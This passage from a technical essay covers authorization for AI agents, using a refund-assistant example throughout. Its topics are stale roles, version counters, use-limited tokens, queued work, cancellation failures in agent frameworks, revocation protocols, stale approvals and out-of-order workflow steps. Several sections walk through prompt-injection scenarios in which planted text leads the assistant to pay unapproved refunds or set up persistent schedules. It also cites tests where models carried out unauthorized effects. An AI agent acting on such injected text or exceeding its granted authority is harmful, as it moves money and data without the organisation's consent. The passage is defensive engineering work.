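The mechanisms also differ in what happens when the database of roles, or the service that issues tokens, is down.

| Mechanism | Longest staleness window | Main cost | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the role on every call | Gap between check and action, plus any lag in the database copy | One database read per call | The code must refuse or use an old role |
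| Short-lived tokens | Token lifetime | Frequent renewals | Tokens work until they expire, then nobody can renew |
| Token introspection | Time for which the application caches replies, if the issuer's reply reflects the change | One round trip per uncached call | The application must refuse or use an old reply |
| Revoke a named token | Delay between the issuer's servers, or the rest of the token's life if the application never contacts the issuer | A record of revoked tokens | The request fails and the token stays valid |
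| End sessions on a role change | Time to delete the session, if every code path triggers it | New logins and lost work | The old session survives if the deletion fails |
| Push change events | Delivery time, or the rest of the token's life if the event never arrives | Compatible software at both ends | No events arrive and old permissions continue |

When a lookup fails, it produces an error, so the developers know they have to decide what to do, but a missing event produces no error. An hour without events could mean either that nobody changed roles or that the sender failed at the start of the hour. The interoperability profile lets a receiver request test messages, which an application could use to detect a broken connection. It could then stop relying on its stored roles.

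Microsoft has had to choose, for whole companies at once, between refusing access and relying on old roles during an outage. Its backup login system stores tokens and sessions for up to three days and cannot process changes to group membership during an outage (Virtualization Review, 2026). By default, access that depends on a role continues according to the role the user had at their latest login. An administrator can turn off this default for a given policy. The backup system then refuses everyone it would need to check, including people who don't belong to the role or group, because it cannot tell who does. Microsoft warns that turning off the default reduces resilience for all users in the organisation.

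### Version counters

A version counter lets an application recognise old permissions. Suppose the application stores a number next to Maya's role, and at 9:45 both that number and the one in her token are 7. When her employer changes her role at 10:00, the database transaction that records the change also raises the stored number to 8. At 10:20 the payment code compares the token's 7 with the current 8 and refuses the call. Maya needs a new token, which will contain the number 8 and her new role.

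Nobody has to find and delete the old copies, because any copy that carries the old number, 7, is now useless wherever it is stored. With four code paths that change roles and three places that keep copies, developers have seven things to get right, because each path must raise the number and each place must compare its copy's number with the current one. Deleting the copies would require twelve, because each path would have to clear all three places. The database can raise the number itself whenever a role changes, so developers can't forget to do it in a new code path. MISP's timestamps worked on the same principle, but one tool didn't update them.

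The payment code still has to read the counter, and if it caches the number for five minutes, the staleness window is five minutes again. In a simple application, reading a counter takes no less work than reading a role, so counters mainly help where permissions take some effort to work out, for instance from a role, several groups and a document's settings. A counter also doesn't change when a temporary role expires, unless a scheduled job raises it at that moment.

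Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses two counters. The first, the authority epoch, advances whenever what the agent may do changes. In Shajari's example, the system authorises a trading agent's order under epoch 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point refuses the order, which now needs a complete new authorisation. The same policy allowed less because the evidence had changed, so a system that checked only for policy edits would have missed the change.

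The second counter, the authorization-basis version, covers changes that affect a particular authorization but leave the agent's authority unchanged. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an order for $8,000 also needs clearance from the compliance department. Compliance gives the clearance and then withdraws it. The agent may still place orders of up to $10,000, so the epoch stays the same, but the basis version advances and the enforcement point therefore refuses the $8,000 order.

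The same distinction applies to Maya's refunds. If she had kept her role and a colleague had withdrawn the approval for one refund at 10:10, a counter attached to her role would not have changed, and the payment would have passed the check. Raising her counter whenever anyone changed an approval would stop that payment, but it would also invalidate everything else she was doing. A number attached to the refund, changed whenever its approval changes, would stop the payment without invalidating her other work.

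So far the evidence supports only the first counter. Shajari built a trading prototype with a simulated broker, and its gateway rejected actions from an old epoch before they reached the broker. The prototype doesn't include the basis version. Shajari also points out that the number may change between the comparison and the effect, so the database has to do both in one operation, for example by marking the refund as paid only if the version is still 8.

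### Counting actions instead of minutes

The damage a stale privilege can allow depends on how fast its holder acts as well as how long it lasts. At two actions a minute, a person using Maya's old role could take 90 actions in the 45 minutes before the token expired. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make 1,350. A five-minute token would limit the agent to 150 calls, and a token that stops working after 20 uses would limit it to 20, however fast it runs.

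If an agent makes v calls a minute with a token that lasts T minutes and is limited to n uses, it can make at most v × T or n calls, whichever is smaller. For a five-minute token limited to 20 uses, the use limit matters only above four calls a minute. At a person's rate of two calls a minute, the token expires after 10 calls. These figures are for one token at a time, and an agent that held three would have three times the allowance.

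They also count from 10:00, but the planted message arrives at 10:20. By then the 60-minute token has 25 minutes left, enough for 750 calls. A five-minute token with the old role would have expired by 10:05, so the attacker could not use it. A 20-use token without a short expiry time might still have all 20 uses left if the assistant had been idle since the demotion. An application that limits uses should therefore also give its tokens a short lifetime.

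If a token can be used only a limited number of times, a server must count the uses, because a signed token can't record them itself. If several servers accept the token, they need a shared counter, which brings back some of the lookups that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. The developers must also decide what counts as a use, since the assistant can message 500 customers in one call. The number of uses can also be a poor measure of harm, since 20 large refunds may cost the company more than 1,350 small ones.

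### Revocation as a caching problem

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues for limits on uses by comparing permissions with computer memory. Processors keep local copies, or caches, of data from main memory. When one processor changes a value, the copies held by the others become out of date, and hardware designers have long had protocols for dealing with this. Parakhin treats a token as a cached copy of a permission and a revocation as a change to the original.

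A common hardware protocol gives each cached copy one of four states, and Parakhin matches each state with a kind of permission. A copy that a processor may modify corresponds to a permission that its holder may delegate. An exclusive copy corresponds to a permission issued to one holder for one task, a shared copy to a role that many users have, and an invalid copy to a revoked permission. The analogy is incomplete because permissions can expire or run out of uses and the hardware copies do not. Its most useful part is probably the state between the authority sending a revocation and the holder confirming it, because unauthorised actions accumulate during that interval.

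Parakhin compares four strategies. In eager revocation, the authority notifies every holder and waits for confirmation. In lazy revocation, the agent periodically checks whether its permission is still valid. A lease is a token that works until it expires. The fourth strategy limits the number of times a token can be used, after which the agent must return to the authority for a new one. This provably caps the damage regardless of speed. If the agent has used a token k times out of n when the authority revokes the permission, it has n − k uses left, and the authority will refuse to renew the token.

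He then simulated three cases, measuring time in steps called ticks. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions over ten runs of each case. In the bounds, v is the number of actions per tick.

| Strategy | Upper bound | Fast sales agent | Payment agents | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Lazy | v × (network delay + check interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
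| Lease | v × token lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limited uses | n for each permission | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent performs 100 actions per tick, and the authority revokes its permission at the start. The network delay is 5 ticks, the lease lasts 60 ticks, the lazy agent checks its permission every 23 ticks, and the use limit is 50 actions. Parakhin calls the 120-fold difference between the lease and the use limit his central empirical result, but it follows directly from the settings, because the lease allows 6,000 actions after revocation (100 × 60) and the use limit allows 50. With a limit of 500, the difference would have been 12-fold. He also reports that the lazy strategy matched its predicted 2,400 actions exactly, but that prediction uses a network delay of 1 tick. The stated delay of 5 ticks would give 2,800.

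In the payment case, ten agents delegate to one another over three levels, and each acts on about half of the ticks. The use limit did slightly worse than the lease, and its results varied much more from run to run. The timing helped the lease, because it lasted 120 ticks and the revocation came at tick 100.

In the third case, a monitor detects that an agent has sped up to 12 actions per tick and automatically revokes its permission. The lease lasts 3,000 ticks but the simulation runs for only 300, so the lease never expires. Parakhin's 184-fold improvement over the lease therefore depends on when the simulation stops. Lazy revocation did better than eager revocation because checking every 10 ticks happened to be quicker than waiting for the broadcast.

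The arithmetic is sound, and the simulations mostly confirm it. A limit on uses helps most when an agent is fast and its tokens last a long time. Parakhin concludes that agents taking more than roughly ten actions a second should not hold tokens limited only by time. Maya's assistant makes one call every two seconds, so a short token lifetime already provides most of the protection she needs.

None of the four strategies makes a fresh check on every call, although a limit of one use would amount to that. Parakhin puts the overhead of renewals at 2% of operations for a limit of 50 uses and 10% for a limit of 10. The share of time could be much higher. The sales agent makes 50 uses in half a tick and a renewal takes a full tick, so if it waited for each renewal, it would spend two-thirds of its time waiting.

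### Whether every call needs a fresh check

Developers who cache permissions usually do so because checking every call is slow and makes the authority service a single point of failure.

The first reason matters little for most agents. A database read typically takes a few milliseconds at most, while the model takes seconds to choose its next tool. Open WebUI already rereads the user's record on every ordinary web request. Microsoft's complaint about round trips concerns calls between separate services on an enormous scale, unlike a retailer with one database.

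The strength of the second objection depends on where the roles are stored. If they are in the same database as the refunds, a fresh check adds no new point of failure, because the application already needs that database to record a payment. If they are stored with an outside identity provider, the objection is serious, because each payment then depends on another company's service, and a strict policy could stop the whole support team from working during an outage.

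The usual reply is that only consequential actions need a fresh check. Suppose three of the agent's 30 calls each minute pay refunds and the rest look things up. The application then needs only three fresh checks a minute, and during an outage Maya's colleagues can still read messages and draft replies while payments wait. Parakhin also varies the strategy by type of work, using eager revocation for financial operations and periodic checks for analytics.

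For payments this reply seems right. It is weaker if "consequential" means "changes something", because reading can do harm that nobody can reverse. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after the authority revokes its access. Shajari also counts disclosure among the effects that may need authorisation. A better test would be whether the company could undo the effect. The agent would then need a fresh check before reading a customer's bank details, but not before reading a help article that any customer can read.

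Developers should specify in the code which tools need a fresh permission check, so that planted text can't change the choice, and new tools should get the check by default. Tools that don't need it can rely on five-minute tokens. At 10:02 Maya's token might still list her as a support lead, and the assistant could use it to open a help article, but the payment code would reread her role and reject the request.

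## Queued tasks, delegated credentials and approvals that outlive a session

A fresh check in the payment tool doesn't help if another program makes the payment. Suppose that at 9:50, while Maya is still a support lead, she asks the assistant to put 40 approved refunds into the evening batch. The assistant makes one tool call, which ends once the application has added 40 entries to a queue. At 10:00 her employer changes her role, deletes her session and revokes her token. At 18:00 a separate program, the queue worker, reads the entries and pays them.

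The worker uses its own service account and never presents Maya's token, so what her employer did at 10:00 doesn't affect it. The refunds are deferred work, meaning queued, scheduled or delegated actions that run after the request that created them. If the worker doesn't look up Maya's current role, her permission to pay refunds has a staleness window of eight hours, even though the application ended her session immediately.

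The company may not want to stop these payments. Maya was entitled to request them and the customers are waiting, so a sensible manager might ask a colleague to take them over. But somebody has to decide that, and nobody will if the company doesn't know the entries exist.

### What an agent can leave behind

Unlike a queue entry, which runs only once, a scheduled task keeps creating new work. If the assistant has set up a weekly email that lists refunded customers, deleting this Friday's email does not stop next Friday's.

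The assistant may also have used Maya's token to obtain a second credential, such as one for booking collections with a courier. The courier issued that credential and set its expiry date, and may never learn that the retailer has revoked the original token. Similarly, a payment provider may reserve money on one request and release it on a later one, but check authority only the first time.

Deferred work can also prolong the effects of prompt injection. Injected text that causes a single successful tool call could create a schedule that keeps running without the model long after the conversation has ended.

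### Cancelling, stopping, revoking and refusing

Administrators have several easily confused controls for stopping tasks, credentials and approvals that outlive a session. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares what each control does and does not establish. The table applies this comparison to the refund assistant.

| Control | What it establishes | What can still happen |
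|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The program running the task has received a request to stop | A tool that has already started may finish, and work it has handed on may continue |
| Stop the process | One program is no longer running | Queue entries, schedules and other companies' services carry on |
| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials obtained with it still work, and so do requests that a service has already accepted |
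| Refuse the effect | The service that would send the money rejects the request | Earlier payments stand, and services without the check still act |

Zhu and Wang point out that two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting agents to each other, treat cancellation as a request to cooperate. Neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped.

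*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests six open-source frameworks for building agents. To test the frameworks alone, Khan wrote small programs with no model in them. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run, and recorded whether the tool's action took place after the framework had reported the cancellation.

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread still carried out its action after cancellation. In three of them, Khan also tried the same tool as a coroutine, a function that pauses at points where Python can interrupt it, and the tool stopped cleanly. In the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even code that pauses in this way kept running. Whether "cancel" works can depend on how the tool is written, which the person pressing the button cannot see.

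Timeouts were less consistent. Three frameworks let the action happen after the caller had received a timeout error, although two of these had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan had to impose the deadline from outside. CrewAI waited past its deadline for the tool to finish before reporting the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt. That seems the most transparent design, since the developer learns of the problem before anyone relies on the timeout.

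Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a long process so that the process can resume after a crash. A step that regularly reported back to the engine received the cancellation and did nothing further, but a step that didn't report back completed its action after the cancellation was visible to the caller. Temporal's documentation includes a warning about this.

He considers late actions less serious than failures of human approval, because each cancellation or timeout leaves at most one action in progress. With some tools, though, a single action can still be serious, such as a call that sends an apology to 500 customers.

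### A worker with two sources of authority

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a withdrawn permission as ended when it can produce no new authorisations and none that it has already produced can still lead to an effect that the system ought to refuse. The second condition can fail even when every copy of Maya's role is correct, because a payment accepted earlier may still be pending.

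Zhu and Wang (September 2026) extend the idea to work spread over several services. They call each source of authority a root, and a root is quiescent when it can no longer cause new effects. Their main counterexample is a remote worker that serves two roots. In the retailer's case, the worker might run jobs for Maya and for Tom, another support lead.

Before Maya's demotion, her task adds a message to a queue and makes a reservation with the payment provider. The administrator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes her token, and sees that the assistant's process has exited. All three controls have worked, but the queue worker then takes the message and turns the reservation into a payment.

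Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment but also halt Tom's legitimate jobs. Leaving it running unchanged would let it keep acting on Maya's old authority, because it is still trusted to run Tom's jobs. Zhu and Wang's protocol aims to stop Maya's work without interrupting Tom's.

Revocation begins with a step called a "cut". A central ledger keeps a version counter for each root. A single transaction raises the counter for Maya's root from 7 to 8 and fixes the list of services and messages that must be accounted for. After the cut, nobody can issue a credential or delegate a task under version 7. Work that already carries version 7 can still go through, because the services that would carry it out may not have received notice of the cut.

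Each of those services therefore records a barrier in its own log and refuses any request under number 7 that comes after the barrier. A request that it accepted before the barrier stands, even if that was after the cut, but the service must then produce a signed receipt for it. The services don't need synchronised clocks, since each compares requests only with its own barrier.

Messages in transit between services need separate treatment. Suppose the queue reports that it is empty just after sending a message to the payment provider, and the provider reports that nothing is pending just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the payment still happens. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier. The sender logs it once, and the receiving side logs exactly one outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Let F be the identifiers on the list fixed at the cut, S those in the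 senders' logs and D those with a logged outcome. The records reconcile only if S = F = D. Comparing totals would be weaker, because a lost message and an unexpected one would cancel out.

If the receiving service accepted a message, it must also account for the job created from it. If either Maya's or Tom's authority is enough for the job, the system can switch it to Tom's in a single transaction, after checking that his authority is current and without changing what the job does. If the job needs both, it can't continue on Tom's alone, because relabelling it as his would let it keep using a withdrawn permission under his name.

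A verifier then collects the evidence and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has its barrier, every earlier acceptance has a receipt, and every message and job is accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** the verifier has found something that can still act, such as an open job or an undelivered message.
- **Indeterminate:** the verifier has found no such leftover, but some of the evidence is missing or contradictory.

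Waiting never justifies changing a verdict from indeterminate to quiescent. Suppose the courier's service offers no way to list pending bookings or refuse old ones. An outside observer can't tell whether nothing is pending or a booking will go through tomorrow. A verifier that declared the service quiescent in the first case would also have to declare it quiescent in the second, where that verdict would be wrong.

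### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang built a single-machine version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases, each with an expected outcome that they had registered. All 17 came out as expected. In the most informative cases, a worker process schedules an action before anyone intervenes, acknowledges the cancellation, and then attempts the action anyway.

| Intervention | Late actions accepted |
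|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and cut, no barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also held after a restart, and against a process that had opened the ledger before the cut and so had an outdated view of it. The worker and its action were the same each time, so the comparison shows fairly clearly that the barrier blocked the action. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

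These tests check whether a program follows its own specification, so 17 out of 17 shouldn't be read as a success rate in the field. The "effects" were harmless entries in a local file, and no outside service took part. Zhu and Wang state these limits explicitly. They also prove that the protocol never wrongly declares a root quiescent, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every effect passes through a service with a barrier. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a forgotten route to the bank. If a service stays unreachable, the protocol may never reach a verdict.

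Even after a quiescent verdict, other roots' work may still be running, Maya's refunds may be half finished, and payments accepted before the barrier remain paid.

A retailer that keeps its role records and task queue in one database needs little of this protocol. Its queue worker can reread Maya's role in the same transaction that marks a refund as paid, and that check serves as the barrier. The protocol is more useful when the work crosses several companies' services, but it is also hardest to introduce there, because each company would have to add its own barriers and receipts.

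### Permissions that outlast their task

Authority can last longer than the task it was granted for, even when nobody has withdrawn it. Suppose Maya had kept her role, and at 9:50 she gave the assistant access to one customer's bank details so that it could correct a refund. The assistant finished at 9:52, but its access token was valid until 10:45.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this authorisation decay. An expiry time limits the damage but is not tied to the task, so the token can remain valid after the work is complete, or expire halfway through and force a new authorisation with no record of what the old one was for. They add that a call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth, after the agent has delegated parts of the work several times.

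Checking Maya's role again doesn't help here, because the role still permits the access. The application has to record why it granted the access and revoke it when that job is done. *CreepScope* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, including permissions that last until the whole task ends and leases that expire after each step. The per-step leases depend on an answer key listing what each step needs, so they show the best that such a scheme could achieve, but a developer could not deploy them.

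*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example of a coding agent that has to carry a new timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent starts with access to the first file, one test file and the program that runs the tests. When it tries to read some unrelated packaging notes, the monitor refuses. When it asks for the second source file, which the developers had listed as available on request, the monitor issues read and write handles that are tied to this one grant and stop working when it closes. Zhu and Wang point out that a call the monitor permitted just before the grant closed may still be in progress, so it needs another check when it takes effect.

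Shorter grants also mean that people must approve requests more often. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests get tired of them and start giving broad permissions with a "remember my approval" option, which brings back the problem that short grants were meant to solve. It seems best to end permissions automatically and ask for approval only for actions with serious consequences.

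In a 2026 survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some revoked access on a schedule or left it until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Delinea, which sells access-control software and stands to gain from a worrying result, ran the survey, and Help Net Security gives no sample size, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the gap is common. Revoking a token is also separate from stopping a process, and some organisations could revoke an agent's credentials immediately but needed longer to end its session.

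### An approval for a file that has changed

An approval can stop being appropriate even if it is recent, unrevoked and unused. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on DSH, a DeepSeek research prototype in which people approve an agent's actions before they run.

In one test, session 1 reads revision 7 of a protected file and queues a change for approval. Meanwhile, session 2 gets its own change approved and saves it as revision 8. Someone then releases session 1's approved change. The dispatcher, the code that carries out approved actions, checks the requester, the file, the type of operation and whether the permission is still in force. All four checks pass, so it overwrites the file and destroys session 2's work.

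A revocation check would not have caught this, because nobody had revoked session 1. The approver had agreed to the change for revision 7, but the target was no longer at that revision. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for two separate rules: the dispatcher must refuse a revoked approval, and it must refuse an approval whose target has moved past the approved revision. DSH enforced only the first rule.

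The live evidence is limited. Of eight planned runs, three stopped during set-up, and only one combined an unrevoked approval with a changed file. That run shows that the overwrite can happen, but not how often. The controlled tests are more thorough. Zhang and colleagues gave 300 approvals to both the original dispatcher and one that also compared revisions. In the 160 cases where the file had changed since the approval, the original dispatcher always overwrote the newer version and the modified one never did. Both carried out the other 140 writes, where the file was unchanged or somebody had approved the write again after the change.

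Comparing revisions is not enough if the comparison and the write are separate steps. The following order of events is possible:

1. The dispatcher reads the file's revision, finds 7, and sees that it matches the approval.
2. Session 2 saves revision 8.
3. The dispatcher writes session 1's change over it.

As with a role check and a payment, the storage system must check the revision and save the file in one indivisible operation. It replaces the contents and raises the revision to 8 only if the revision is still 7. If session 2 has already saved, the condition fails and session 1's attempt leaves the file unchanged. If session 1 saves first, session 2's approval no longer matches the file's current revision.

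Databases offer this kind of conditional update. With an ordinary file, every program that writes to it has to go through the same dispatcher or respect the same lock, and someone who opens the file in a text editor can bypass both.

Making approvals expire quickly is no substitute for the revision check. Zhang and colleagues note that a short limit discards approvals that a careful reviewer took time over, while a long one leaves room for quick edits. The revision check has a drawback that their tests couldn't reveal, because the tests counted every newer revision as a conflict. If session 2 had only corrected a spelling mistake on another page, the reviewer might have been happy for session 1's change to go ahead, but would now have to approve it again.

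Refunds have the same weakness. A colleague approves a $40 refund for a customer, and before the evening batch runs, someone changes the bank account on the refund record. The approval is still valid, so the batch would send the money to an account the colleague never saw. To prevent this, the application should store the approved version of the refund record with the approval, and the payment code should pay only if that version is still current.

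*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In five, an approval was still accepted after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. A version check would not help with those 12, so the approval also has to name the exact action, and the code has to compare that with what it is about to do.

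Santos-Grueiro proposes that, when the effect takes place, the service confirm that the approval is live, that the facts behind it still hold and that it covers this exact effect. Alternatively, the service can use up a single-use permission in the same indivisible operation as the effect. He also tested whether models would avoid unauthorised effects if the prompt stated the authorisation rule. When they received timely notice of a change, three of the five models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the other two did less well. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the task with an unauthorised effect, even where they could have discovered the change by reading a record. Sending the notice is worthwhile, but the service still needs its own check.

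### What revocation cannot undo

Even a perfect barrier affects only the operations that come after it. Zhou and Zhang argue that the meaning of revocation has to depend on how far an operation has progressed. Withdrawing access to a data source blocks future reads, but the agent may already have saved a copy, so the application needs separate controls on what happens to that copy. Once the agent has submitted a request to another service, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request. The retailer has to ask the other service to stop, and some services offer no way to do so.

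Sometimes nobody knows whether an operation was completed before access was revoked. Suppose the assistant sends a payment request at 9:59 and receives no reply before Maya's demotion at 10:00. Revocation prevents the assistant from trying again, but it's still unclear whether the bank paid. If the application marks the refund as unpaid, a colleague may pay it a second time. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record as unresolved, along with the authorisation it was sent under, until the other service confirms what happened. Any spending limit should count the money as possibly spent. Holding that money indefinitely could block useful work, so somebody has to follow up on the payment.

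Payment systems normally guard against double payment with an identifier that stays the same when a program repeats a request. After a timeout, an agent may unintentionally defeat this safeguard by making a new plan, such as splitting a refund in two or issuing store credit with a different tool. The bank then cannot recognise the new request as a repeat.

Revocation also cannot recall data that has already been sent. If the assistant has emailed a list of customers' bank details to a stranger, changing Maya's permissions will not delete the stranger's copy.

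## Workflow steps that run out of order

Suppose Maya's employer never demoted her, and at 10:20 the planted message asks the assistant to pay a refund that a colleague has verified but nobody has approved. Her role lets her pay refunds, so even a payment tool that rereads her role on every call will send the money unless it also checks for the approval.

This payment is an out-of-order step. To refuse it, the application needs the refund's workflow state (the record of its completed steps) and a rule for which steps may follow each step.

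### The refund process as a state machine

A state machine is a set of states that something can be in, with rules for moving between them. The retailer's refund process has five states and could follow these rules:

| Current state | Step | New state | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Request | Requested | Any support employee |
| Requested | Verify | Verified | Any support employee |
| Requested | Reject | Rejected | Any support employee |
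| Verified | Approve | Approved | A support lead who did not request the refund |
| Verified | Reject | Rejected | A support lead |
| Approved | Withdraw approval | Verified | A support lead |
| Approved | Pay | Paid | A support lead |

No row starts from "paid" or "rejected", so those states are final. An existing refund can be in any of five states, and five steps can change it (verify, approve, reject, withdraw approval and pay). The table allows six of the 25 combinations of state and step. The application enforces the workflow only if it refuses the other 19.

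The table should also include exceptions. If managers may skip verification for refunds under $20, it should contain that transition and its condition. Otherwise somebody will probably build a way around the table for managers, and other callers may find it.

### Why a role check is not enough

A role check tests whether the company's roles allow Maya to perform the pay step. An order check tests whether the table lists the pay step for the refund's current state. The payment should run only if both checks pass.

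The role check does not depend on r. Maya is a support lead, so she passes it for every refund, whatever its state. With no other check, her assistant could pay a refund that nobody has verified, that a colleague has rejected, or that the company has already paid.

Taking the permission away from Maya would not solve this, because she needs it for refunds that do have approval. Renaming it "pay approved refunds" would not help either, unless the code behind the name reads the refund's record. The rule that an approver must not be the requester also depends on that record, since a role can show that Tom is a support lead but not whether he requested this refund.

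### How the standards describe it

MITRE's catalogue entry for this mistake, *CWE-841*, covers software that requires an actor to do several things in sequence during a session but does not properly ensure the sequence. In MITRE's example, a file server should require users to log in before doing anything else. The server checks that a user has logged in and owns a file before sending it, but makes neither check before listing files, so someone who has not logged in can list any directory. The corrected code adds both checks to the list command.

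The programmer knew the rule but applied it to one command and not another, much as Open WebUI's developers fixed some of the paths that changed a role and missed others. MITRE also counts interrupted or late steps as faults of this kind, so paying a refund six months after its approval might qualify, even though the steps ran in the right order.

Version 4 of OWASP's verification standard has a matching requirement, *Only business logic flows for the same user in sequential step order*. An application must process the steps of a business process in order, without skipping any, and for the same user. The requirement applies at all three of the standard's levels, including the most basic.

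The phrase "for the same user" suits a checkout, where one shopper fills a basket, enters an address and pays, but it fits Maya's refunds poorly because a second person has to approve each one. Every step must apply to the same refund, so the application should store the workflow state with the refund rather than in anybody's session.

The same chapter, which Cornucopia's *Business Logic Security* reproduces, also requires each step to take a realistic time for a human, so that nobody submits transactions too quickly. An assistant that legitimately requests and verifies a refund within two seconds would break this rule. A company that adds an agent may have to relax the rule, which would remove a control that also slows attackers.

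### Stale roles, races and bad rules

An out-of-order step can look like a stale privilege, because in both cases the application pays a refund that it should have refused. One way to tell them apart is to have Maya log out and in again, so that her session holds her current role. If the payment still goes through without an approval, the application is not enforcing the order. The two faults can also occur together, and fixing one check does not fix the other. In the original example, Maya has lost her permission at 10:00. If the refund also lacks an approval, the payment tool should refuse it for both reasons.

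An outdated cached record can make a workflow step run out of order. Suppose a colleague withdraws a refund's approval at 10:10, but at 10:20 the payment tool reads a copy of the refund record cached at 10:05, which still has the status "approved". The payment is out of order according to the current record in the database, but the cause is old data, as with a stale role. The developers have already written the order check, so they only need to give it current data.

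A race between two requests is a different fault from a missing order check. If two calls to pay the same approved refund arrive together, both may read "approved" before either changes the status to "paid", and the company pays twice, although either call alone would have been correct. If the calls arrive a minute apart, the application refuses the second, whereas an application with no order check pays both times regardless of the gap. Version 4 of OWASP's standard has a separate requirement for races. The same conditional update that protects a file from two competing edits fixes this fault. The database marks the refund as paid only if its status is still "approved".

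Agents can cause races without an attacker. Many models can request several tool calls in one reply, and some programs run those calls in parallel. If the model requests a verification and an approval together, the approval may reach the database first. It then takes effect before the verification unless the application checks the order, in which case the approval fails and the model has to try again.

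Sometimes the application enforces its rules exactly, but the rules are flawed. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, part of Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, includes a sample reimbursement tool that requires a manager's approval for amounts above $1,000. Someone who wanted $3,000 without asking a manager could submit four claims of $750, each of which follows the permitted order. To prevent this, the company would have to change the policy, for instance by limiting each person's monthly total. OWASP lists per-user limits as a separate requirement.

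### Where applications wrongly keep the order

The oldest mistake is to rely on the sequence of screens to enforce the order of steps. Suppose the refund page shows a "Pay" button only after a colleague has approved the refund, but the code behind the button doesn't check for that approval. Anyone who sends the payment request without using the page can skip the approval.

Researchers studied this problem in web applications long before anyone connected them to language models. In 2010, Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* that these applications consist of modules that a caller can invoke in any order. Users mostly follow the links and forms they see, so those paths get plenty of testing, but a missing check on another path to the same function may go unnoticed.

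In *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014) tested seven shopping cart applications that millions of online stores used. They found ten previously unknown flaws, five of which let a shopper pay less or nothing. The researchers also looked for repeated operations and for values that a shopper could swap between sessions, so the ten flaws are not a count of skipped steps.

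Both groups say that a general-purpose scanner struggles with these flaws because it doesn't know what the application is supposed to do. In Pellegrino and Balzarotti's example, adding the same product to a basket several times is normal, but adding the same discount code several times probably isn't. Written specifications almost never exist, so in many companies the screens may be the only complete description of the process. An agent that calls the functions behind the screens doesn't have that description.

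A second wrong place for the workflow state is a field that the caller can set. The payment tool might accept an argument called "approved" and pay whenever it is true. Or the assistant might have a general tool for editing refund records, including their status. Every support employee is allowed to correct a customer's address, so the role check on the editing tool succeeds, and the model can change "verified" to "approved" without a second person's approval. The payment tool then reads the status from the database, as it should, but the status is wrong.

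Agent developers also put the order of steps in the system prompt. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0* illustrates this with a refund agent that has five tools. The prompt tells the model to verify the purchase history, check the refund policy, issue the refund if the customer is eligible, email the customer and close the ticket, and to follow these steps strictly. But the refund tool is available from the start, and nothing in the agent's definition besides the prompt prevents the model from calling it before completing the first two steps.

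Google says that the model may skip a step when its context is crowded, or dismiss a failed step as irrelevant and carry on. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an agent might follow a standard process correctly 95 times in 100. Even a much better rate would be poor for payments, because an attacker who can send text to the model can try to cause the failures. Google's remedy is to use ordinary code to control the order of steps.

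The program around the model may treat the conversation history as the workflow state. It might search earlier messages for a colleague's approval or a result from the verification tool, and let the payment proceed if it finds one. But the history includes text from customers, outside documents and the model itself, so "Tom has approved this refund" could have come from any of them. Programs also shorten long histories to save space, which may remove the record of a completed step.

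Structured confirmations are better than free text, but the program still has to check who sent them. In one version of Google's reimbursement sample, the tool pauses until somebody confirms the request. If the amount is above $1,000, it then reports that a manager approved it. The code checks only that a confirmation arrived, and Google's web interface shows the "Confirm" button to the user who is talking to the agent. The sample moves no money, but a developer who copied it into a real application would record the requester's own click as a manager's approval.

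### Why agents expose these gaps

A support employee who uses the refund page sees the steps one at a time. To skip the approval, she would have to work out what request the "Pay" button sends and send it herself. Few employees would know how, and fewer would want to. The company could run such an application for years without anyone making a payment out of order, and its developers could reasonably think the code enforced the process.

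The assistant has a list of functions, each with a name, a description and some arguments. Developers often build this list by wrapping functions that the application's screens already use, but this doesn't preserve the order that the screens imposed. The model can then call the payment function first as easily as last.

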